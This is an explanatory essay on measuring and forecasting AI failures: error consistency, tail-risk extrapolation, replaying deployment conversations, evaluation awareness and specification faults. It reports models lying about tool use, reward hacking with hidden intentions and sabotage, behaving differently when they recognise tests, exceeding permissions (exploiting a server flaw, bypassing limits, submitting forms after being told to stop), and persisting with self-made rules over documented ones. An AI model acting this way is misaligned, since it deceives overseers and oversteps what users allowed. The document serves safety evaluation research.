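Hägele and colleagues' clearest finding was that error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer on average. Error-incoherence also rose with the number of actions in SWE-bench. Accuracy was generally lower on the questions with longer reasoning, so the rise was not just a by-product of a higher success rate.

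Questions that take more reasoning are also harder, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

This is a good control for difficulty, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes scattered errors. On some questions, a long argument may be able to make more of the options plausible than a short one can. A model may also reason for longer on the runs where it happens to struggle. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. It should have risen if length itself caused the scatter, which suggests that long reasoning mostly accompanied scattered errors rather than causing them.

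Newer models may not show the same link between long reasoning and errors. *HyperLogic* (2026), a test of logical reasoning in Chinese, found that on the hardest third of its problems, Claude Opus 5 used a median of 73,400 tokens of reasoning for correct answers and 9,500 for wrong ones. The study did not measure error-incoherence, but these figures suggest that the model failed mostly when it stopped early, not when it reasoned for too long.

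### Larger models

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all groups of MMLU questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Llama 3.

Faulty answer keys could account for part of the result on easy questions. Hägele and colleagues assume every key is correct. If a few are wrong, a model that knows the right answer will be marked wrong for the same answer on every run, and these cases will make up a larger share of the errors as real mistakes disappear.

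Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern with different models and a stricter definition. As Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but the number of errors repeated in every sample stayed about the same or rose slightly. This is a problem for methods that use disagreement between samples to catch mistakes. For one Llama model on science questions, one such method had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied but 0.46, worse than guessing, for repeated errors.

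Hägele and colleagues give two other pieces of evidence that larger or more intelligent systems are more incoherent. In one experiment, they trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The networks ran at a temperature of zero, so the variance came from different starting points and not from repeated runs.

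In a survey from Sohl-Dickstein's essay, five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. These rankings record the opinions of 11 people and add very little to the measurements.

### Accidents or wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. In a blog post about the paper, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

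A LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper gives "incoherence" a narrow technical meaning and then draws conclusions that depend on the word's ordinary meaning. The post also says the claims about model size are misleading. For example, Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell as the models grew on four of five groups of questions.

One of the researchers replied under the post that they agreed with some of this, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had studied. They have since revised the blog post to refer to incoherence "in errors", call the results "a piece of evidence", and say that the relationship with intelligence is inconsistent. The revised version still includes the inference about industrial accidents.

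How far the results support it depends on what the measure can detect. Bias is defined only relative to a target. If the answer key changed so that one of the scattered model's 20% options became correct, the model's variance would still be 0.72, but its bias² would rise from 0.48 to 0.88. Its error-incoherence would fall from 0.6 to 0.45, even though the model had not changed. Choosing the right target is a separate problem, and often a hard one when an agent does open-ended work.

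Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Part of a system's bias can come from training that rewards the wrong thing, and they believe their tasks involved little of this kind of bias. Where it is present, they worry it will dominate as other errors shrink. For example, a shop might train its agent to close complaints quickly, and the agent might learn to refuse them all. The agent would then be consistently pursuing the wrong goal, and nothing in the experiments suggests that such failures will become less common. The researchers therefore recommend more work on badly chosen training goals.

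Varied actions can also serve a single goal. An agent determined to keep the shop's money might tell one customer that the form is missing, another that the deadline has passed and a third that the payment system is down. Its messages would look erratic, but the shop would keep the money every time. This is a particular problem for the open-ended safety questions, where the researchers had no target and measured only how much the text of the answers varied. A commenter on the LessWrong post makes the same point about games in which the best strategy is to choose moves at random.

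Error-incoherence compares separate runs, so it can miss danger within a single run. If an agent competently pursued a different wrong goal to the end of each run, its error-incoherence would be high, but it could do serious harm in every run. An agent that tells the same lie about a refund in one conversation out of 1,000 would have an error-incoherence of 0.999 on a pass-or-fail test. The LessWrong post uses the example of a system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 to question why high incoherence should be reassuring.

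Another commenter argues that scattered failures are some evidence that a very capable system doesn't have a wrong goal. A system with such a goal should usually know the best way to reach it, so its failures ought to be consistent. This seems right for goals that show up in the tests. It doesn't help with a system that hides its goal and behaves well during testing, because the tests would then measure only its ordinary mistakes.

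The paper also argues from theory that a language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each step of its output leads to the next, and that only a tiny fraction of all possible dynamical systems steadily optimize one fixed objective. The LessWrong post replies that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English. Developers don't pick systems at random, and they train heavily for success on long tasks. The theoretical argument therefore adds little, and the case for expecting industrial accidents rests on the experiments, which support it only weakly.

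### Later evidence

Later studies use other measures, so none is a direct replication. Some fit the picture of accidents. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long-running agents, describes results from Vending-Bench, the simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs where it fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), researchers inserted a misleading passage into questions from a graduate economics exam. Models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer, while those that reason by default gave slightly less consistent answers. Both kinds lost about the same accuracy.

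Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, seems to contradict this. Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning, so Althoubi could compare the two modes using the same weights. The chance that two wrong answers to the same problem were identical was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. On a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 30% to 49% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The result held when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

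The two findings are compatible, because error-incoherence also depends on how often a model is right. Suppose reasoning makes the scattered model answer correctly 80% of the time and give the same wrong answer the rest of the time. The chance that two wrong answers match rises from one in three to 100%, but error-incoherence also rises, from 0.6 to 0.8. The studies also made different comparisons. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer reasoning with shorter.

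Studies of practical tasks have mostly found consistent errors. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models predict how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, so repeating the runs did almost nothing to correct its mistakes.

*MortarBench* (2026) gave models mortgage questions in two versions, each with its own set of documents. An error on the first version made an error on the second 6.8 times as likely for GPT-5.5 and 10.7 times as likely for a Gemini model. These ratios show that errors cluster on certain questions, which could be because those questions are hard. The study's conclusion that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs and not from chance is therefore too strong. If a model had a 50% chance of error on a tenth of the questions and a 2% chance on the rest, a first error would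 make a second about eight times as likely, although the model would not be consistently wrong about anything.

A more direct approach is to read what agents did. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) examined 100 failed attempts by 12 models at tasks where the agent had to work out the true requirements from a project's records. In 25 of them, the agent replaced a documented rule with its own version and defended its version from one submission to the next. In another 21, the agent's own check showed the violation, but the agent didn't fix it in any of its four submissions. Only 24 ended in a collapse, such as repeating the same call. Collapses were much more common among the small open models than among frontier models.

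Persisting with a wrong rule is hardly plotting, and the agents may have chosen different wrong rules on different runs. But these failures look even less like those of a plant operator distracted by poetry, because most of the agents worked steadily on the task while misunderstanding what it required.

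## Forecasting rare and new misbehaviour before release

To tell consistent errors from random ones, a researcher needs some errors to examine. Before a release, the misbehaviour that worries a developer most may not have appeared at all. Suppose the shop runs 1,000 test conversations with its refund agent, and the agent never promises a refund and then withholds it. If the true rate of broken promises is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of such a clean result is

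(1 − p)^1000

If the agent breaks a promise in about 0.3% of conversations, the test has a 5% chance of finding no broken promises. Finding none therefore rules out rates above about 0.3% at 95% confidence, but a rate just below that remains possible. At 0.3%, the agent would break about 3,000 promises in a million conversations.

For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives a limit of 0.003% for 100,000 conversations. To rule out a rate of one in a million, the shop would need about 3 million clean conversations.

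These limits hold only if the test conversations resemble real ones, the shop notices every failure, and the trials are independent. If the shop tried 100 different requests ten times each, and each request always ends the same way, the 1,000 conversations count as only 100 trials, and the limit is 3%.

### Queries that have not failed yet

A test without failures can still show how close the system came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to a given query shows a given behaviour. Two customer messages that both passed the shop's test look the same in a pass-or-fail record, even if one leads to a false promise once in 2,000 attempts and the other once in 10 million.

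Models often have a small but non-zero probability of giving a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 plainly harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge scored the answers, and its mistakes may account for some of the increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one.

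Sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so for most of their experiments Jones and colleagues chose one specific harmful answer and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly that text. This takes a single pass through the network, but it leaves out answers that give the same information in different words.

### Extending the line

More queries bring a greater chance of meeting an unusually dangerous one. To forecast how dangerous the worst will be, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

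ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a higher probability. They then look at S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ, and assume that for the highest scores its logarithm follows a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. Among n queries, the highest score should be near the level that one query in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives the forecast:

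ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in a million. The tenth highest of 1,000 is roughly a one-in-100 query, so a line through these two points gives:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 (from the test) | −2.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 (from the test) | −2.22 |
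| 10,000 | 0.0022 | −1.81 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | −1.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 | −1.00 |

Each tenfold increase in queries raises the score by the same amount. No query in the test came close to producing the behaviour reliably, but the developer should expect the worst of a million queries to produce it about once in 15 attempts.

The straight line is an assumption. In extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the largest values from many different distributions approach one of three shapes. One of these, the Gumbel, gives the straight line. Jones and colleagues offer an informal argument for expecting the Gumbel here, but their main support is that the highest scores they measured often lay close to a line.

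Small probabilities add up over many queries, so a forecast of the worst query captures only part of the risk. If users send 200,000 queries and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, there is an 86% chance of at least one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this combined chance the aggregate risk, and estimate it by drawing probabilities at random from the measured scores and the extended line.

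### How accurate the tail forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on 19 topics where a useful answer could help someone cause serious physical harm. A language model wrote 100,000 queries on each topic. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among another 10,000 to 90,000.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. But the average error across all forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside the tenfold range must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these errors were small in absolute terms. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores,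 had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The straight-line forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve forecasts.

Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts of behaviour that nobody was deliberately provoking. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, for ordinary jobs in areas such as sales and medicine. Under each prompt, the model answered multiple-choice questions where one option was to seek power or avoid being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 5 percentage points on average. When no prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell-curve forecast. They caution that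 a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

### Why a tail forecast can be too high or too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains both kinds of error. Chance usually pushes the forecast up. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but on a logarithmic average it is closer to one in 1,800. The error is much smaller for the tenth highest score, which the method treats as one in 100 when it is about one in 105. Because the method makes the top score look more common than it is, the line rises too steeply.

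The forecast comes out too low when the test set lacks a kind of query that causes misbehaviour. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that a program had optimized against it. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the forecast comes from a line fitted only to ordinary prompts, which gives no information about the attacks.

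The same problem seems to occur with prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tried. They tested only one narrow behaviour on one dataset, but the result is a good reason not to assume that forecasts will mostly overestimate the risk, as they did for Jones and colleagues.

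Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that its worst scores fall closer to the line. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. They warn that a model could learn to lower its measured score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They therefore recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

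### Making rare failures common on purpose

Importance sampling estimates the rate of rare failures without extrapolating. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. Suppose the original gives harmful answers once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model once in ten. Then 500 samples from the altered model yield about 50 harmful answers, which together count as 0.05 of a failure. Dividing 0.05 by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original 500 times would probably yield no failures.

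This works for a query the researchers already have. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change a query's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording poorly predicts the risk customers will encounter. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) varies the prompts instead. A program generates random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme responses, varies them and repeats the process. If each round keeps the most extreme 10%, five rounds reach responses with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The program can do this with as few as 200 prompts, and it found extremely long responses in every model tested. But the probability refers to artificial prompts that the program assembles from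 random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues say it does not estimate how often the behaviour will occur after release.

A developer may also want to see what a rare failure would look like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for finding the most plausible conversations in which a chosen behaviour occurs. Seeing these conversations could help a developer prepare for the behaviour, even without a reliable estimate of how often it occurs.

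### Replaying old conversations

Forecasting how often a model will misbehave in use requires queries like the ones real users send, and a company that already runs a chatbot has plenty of them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI reuses these queries. The researchers sample conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply.

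An automated audit searches these replies for unlisted kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers add any new kinds to the list and fix the instructions for a grader, another language model that checks each reply against every category. The share of replies in a category is the forecast of that category's rate after release. After release, the same grader checks real conversations so the researchers can compare the forecast with the outcome.

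A behaviour that never appears does not get a forecast of zero. If it appears K times in N replies, the forecast is

(K + ½)/(N + 1)

so none in 200,000 replies gives a forecast of about 1 in 400,000. The limit that such a clean sample supports at 95% confidence is much higher, about 1 in 67,000.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. About 700,000 were with the newest model, GPT-5.4, and served mainly to check the forecasts. The study excluded business accounts, OpenAI's coding product and conversations with attached files, so the results provide little evidence about those uses.

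Eleven of the 20 categories covered forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine covered conduct, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

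Williams and colleagues judged the method by whether the list of categories was complete, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close the forecast rate was to the real one.

### Direction and rate

For comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In its system card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI says it deliberately made these tests difficult and that failure rates on them do not represent average use. GPT-5.1, for instance, failed 29% of the harassment prompts, but only about 0.07% of its replies to real users were harassing.

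Such tests could still show whether a new model is better or worse than the last. Across nine categories and three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 of them, and the older tests did in 7.

Three of the older tests' six misses were on extremist content. Every model had a perfect score on those tests, so they could not show any change, and Williams and colleagues counted the ties as errors. Without those cases, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 cases and the older tests in 7. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 out of 27 cases and the older tests in 16. The simulation did better on each count, but the headline comparison makes the gap look wider than it usually was.

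The forecast rates were usually close. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. These are some of the GPT-5.4 figures, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
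| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate. The rate tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and anyone who assumed no change between the models would have missed the increase. But for fabricated facts and "calculator hacking", assuming no change was more accurate than the forecast. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

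Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than the assumption of unchanged rates. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score was the negative log-likelihood, a proper scoring rule that penalizes a forecast more heavily the less likely it made the observed counts. Common behaviours dominate this average. The simulation would have had the better average if the fabricated facts category had been excluded, while a forecast for extremist content that was too low by a factor of more than three hardly affected the result.

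Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in those categories. A developer also can't know beforehand which categories will change that much. Where rates changed less, the simulation was more accurate in only 3 of 9 categories.

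The simulation estimated rates better than the older tests did in 6 of 9 categories, and the average difference was barely statistically significant. Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the older tests' estimates after seeing the outcomes.

### A wrong rate and a missing category

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI's post *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations* (2025) traces it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. Nobody had a category for this misbehaviour beforehand, so nobody had forecast it.

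By the time of GPT-5.4, calculator hacking was a known behaviour. The simulation still forecast it badly, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. OpenAI already had a category and a grader for calculator hacking, so it could measure the error soon after release and look for its cause.

Omitting a category can do more damage because no forecast score includes it. A developer could predict all 20 listed rates perfectly and still release a model with a serious problem that isn't on the list. Assigning a probability to unlisted scenarios, as Kaplan and Garrick advise, would at least show that the list may be incomplete, but it wouldn't tell the developer what to look for.

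The audit is meant to find such behaviours. When Williams and colleagues ran it on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it would have flagged calculator hacking. This is encouraging because GPT-5.1's own replies revealed the problem, even though the replayed conversations came from GPT-5, which did not show it. However, this is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common and already known to the researchers.

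For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and an audit of real conversations found no new kinds. The threshold rests on the assumption that the audit catches any behaviour that appears at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 0.003% would appear about 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, so it would very probably appear at least ten times. But the researchers have not shown that the audit catches every behaviour that appears that often, and a subtle form of deception could appear hundreds of times without an automated auditor recognizing it.

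### Where the errors came from

A replay can give a wrong forecast because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the simulated setting differs from the real product. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release.

Suppose a behaviour's true rate is 30 per 100,000 replies. Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations gives a rate of 15, and replaying GPT-5.2's gives 20. The first replay used the right conversations, so its error comes from the simulated setting, which halved the rate. Using the older conversations then raised the rate by a third, from 15 to 20. The two errors partly cancel, so the final forecast is too low by a factor of 1.5 rather than 2.

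In the study, the simulated setting caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a software problem, since fixed, that made the simulation produce replies differently from the live product. If they are right, later forecasts should be noticeably better.

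Changes in what users ask may be harder to correct for. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during that time. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have been a better guide.

The grader may also make errors, and comparing forecasts with outcomes can't reveal them because the same grader produces both numbers. If it misses half of all fabricated facts both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are too low. To detect deceptive behaviour, the grader often relies on the model's written reasoning, so it could fail if future models reason less openly.

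A realistic setting is much harder to build for agents. A refund agent can't pay out real money during a replay, and the stock and order records will have changed since the original conversation. In a separate experiment on coding agents inside OpenAI, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. Another model, asked to tell real runs from simulated ones, mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model had none of this help, the rate was 11.6%.

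OpenAI still uses the method. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious warnings for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. This compares two simulated rates, so it doesn't show how closely either matches the rate in actual use.

Researchers outside the company don't have its private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Using 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, Williams and colleagues made forecasts that were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors for behaviours involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. An outside auditor of a refund agent would therefore need a different set of conversations.

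### When a model recognizes a test

A test gives a misleading rate if the model behaves differently because it has recognized the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the conversations it takes for tests and 2% of those it takes for real. If it recognizes 99% of the test conversations, its measured rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 0.12%

If the model mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its rate of misbehaviour in use is about 1.9%, roughly 16 times the rate measured in testing. A larger test would only measure the wrong rate more precisely. Recognising a test could also raise the measured rate, for instance if a model treats an artificial scenario as a game and plays the villain.

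Models easily recognize conventional tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of each group of conventional tests as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It often recognized a test by its format, such as an exam-style question.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 explicitly mentioned being tested for alignment in 27% of one group of tests designed to reveal scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones. By both measures, replays were far closer to real use than the conventional tests were.

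OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The news site Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found low rates of misbehaviour in a recent model, GPT-6 Astra, but did not consider them substantial evidence about its alignment because the model showed so much awareness of being tested.

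Replaying real conversations greatly reduces this source of error, at least for GPT-5.2 in ordinary chats. A more capable model might detect smaller discrepancies, such as a tool response that doesn't quite fit the date, so developers will have to repeat the measurement for each new model.

### What remains out of reach

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 200,000 messages would still occur 5,000 times in a billion messages.

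Even a very large sample can miss rarer events. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. If the failure turns up once, the measured rate will be one in a million, ten times too high. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance, as importance sampling does, but this requires knowing which conversations are risky.

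Extrapolating from the tail can forecast rarer misbehaviour, but nobody has checked these forecasts at the scale of a major release. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would span six, and any change in the trend over that range could make the forecast badly wrong. They also did not study attackers who change their queries after seeing how a model responds.

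Neither method can show how a model will behave in situations missing from the sample. If the shop gives its refund agent a new tool for issuing store credit, the old conversations won't include a customer who has learned to exploit it, even if the shop replays more of them or gives extra weight to the riskiest.

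## Surprise to an observer and failure to meet a specification

If a customer learns to exploit the agent's new store-credit tool and no forecast covered this, the developer will be surprised. But whether the agent has failed depends on what it should do, not on what anyone expected. Reports of AI incidents often don't distinguish surprise from failure. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) mentions six reports that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in AI models. Behaviour can be unexpected but harmless, or concerning even though the developer's tests predicted it.

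### Three things called a specification

"Specification" is ambiguous too. People use the word for:

- a behavioural specification, which states what the system should and should not do (for the refund agent, the shop's returns policy; for OpenAI's models, a public document called the Model Spec);
- a training objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down, such as the share of automatic tests that a model's code passes;
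- an evaluator's statistical model, the assumptions behind a forecast, for example that each conversation has an independent 1 in 50,000 chance of ending in an invalid refund.

Suppose the shop's policy is to refund only items that customers return within 30 days. The developer trained the agent to minimize complaints, and an evaluator who uses the statistical model above expects two invalid refunds in 100,000 conversations. In use, the agent violates the policy 35 times because it pays whenever a late customer threatens to complain, which is the behavior its training rewarded. The evaluator's forecast was far too low, but nothing required the agent to match it. If the agent had paid exactly two invalid refunds, the forecast would have been right, but both refunds would still have violated the policy. The evaluator can correct the forecast by raising it to 35, but that won't reduce the number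 of invalid refunds.

A model can also satisfy its training objective in ways that nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) studied this in an experimental model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. The model met the objective as written by, for example, ending the program early with a code that signals success, so that the tests appeared to pass. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so. A developer who looked only at the reward could have missed the sabotage, because it was not part of the objective.

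### When the specification is at fault

Engineers had terms for such cases long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system's function as what its makers intend it to do, and the functional specification as a description of that function. A service failure occurs when the service users receive departs from the function. A fault is the cause, and an error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.

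Suppose someone enters the shop's 30-day return limit into the agent's instructions as 3 days. The wrong number is a fault, which lies dormant until a customer tries to return a lamp on the tenth day. The agent then decides to refuse, which is an error, and the failure occurs when the customer receives the refusal. If a manager overrules the decision before the message goes out, the error does not cause a failure.

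The agent followed its written instructions exactly, but Avižienis and colleagues would still count this as a failure, because they judge a system by its function rather than by the specification that describes it. If a service complies with its specification and is still unacceptable, the specification is at fault. It may leave something out, or it may contain a mistake, such as a contradiction, an unwarranted assumption or, as in this case, a typing error.

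A training objective also describes the function in a form that a computer can calculate, so the same analysis applies to it. If a model gets full marks by making the tests appear to pass, the fault is in the objective. A statistical model, by contrast, describes what somebody thinks the system will do, so a departure from it isn't a service failure. Avižienis and colleagues list fault forecasting, which estimates how many faults a system has, how often they will occur and what they will cause, among the means of making a system dependable. A bad forecast is a failure of that work, and the evaluator is responsible for it.

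They also distinguish service failures from a dependability failure, which occurs when service failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. If the shop will tolerate five invalid refunds in 100,000 conversations and gets two, it has two service failures but no dependability failure. The limit itself can be wrong. The first specification for AAS, a planned American air traffic control system, allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, which Avižienis and colleagues give as an example of an unjustifiably high requirement. A new contract in 1994 allowed five minutes, after a development failure that had wasted $1.5 billion.

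Giving intentions priority over a specification's text is risky because intentions are easy to revise. A shop that regrets an expensive refund can say it never meant to pay refunds of that kind. Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognize one only from its consequences. It therefore seems best to record both whether an action complied with the text and whether it served the specification's purpose, and to amend the text when the answers differ.

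### Expected or unexpected, conforming or violating

Crossing an observer's expectations with a behavioural specification gives four combinations, and there are real or realistic cases of each:

| | Conforms to the specification | Violates the specification |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | The agent pays a routine refund | GPT-5.4 lies about its tools at about the rate that OpenAI forecast |
| **Unexpected** | A model produces a valid proof that nobody thought it could find | Claude Haiku 4.5 submits forms after an instruction to stop before submitting |

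An accurate forecast can make a violation look like part of the plan. OpenAI's forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools was very accurate, but users still received the lies. An expected failure can also be good engineering. Avižienis and colleagues call a system "fail-controlled" if it fails only in specified ways and to an acceptable extent, such as by going silent instead of sending out wrong values. A refund agent that stops and calls a person whenever it loses contact with the order database is failing in a way the shop can prepare for.

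A proof can surprise observers and still meet its specification. OpenAI did not know at what loss its models would begin to produce groundbreaking mathematics, so the results were a surprise. But a mathematician who asks for a proof and gets a valid one has received what they specified. A proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step, gives the same verdict whether or not anyone expected the proof. However, it can't detect an error in the specification. If someone translated the problem into the checker's language incorrectly, the model may have found a valid proof of a different statement.

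The last case comes from Anthropic's report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). It covers Claude models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data, and used link shorteners to evade a limit in one of their tools. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes the form submissions in more detail. Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

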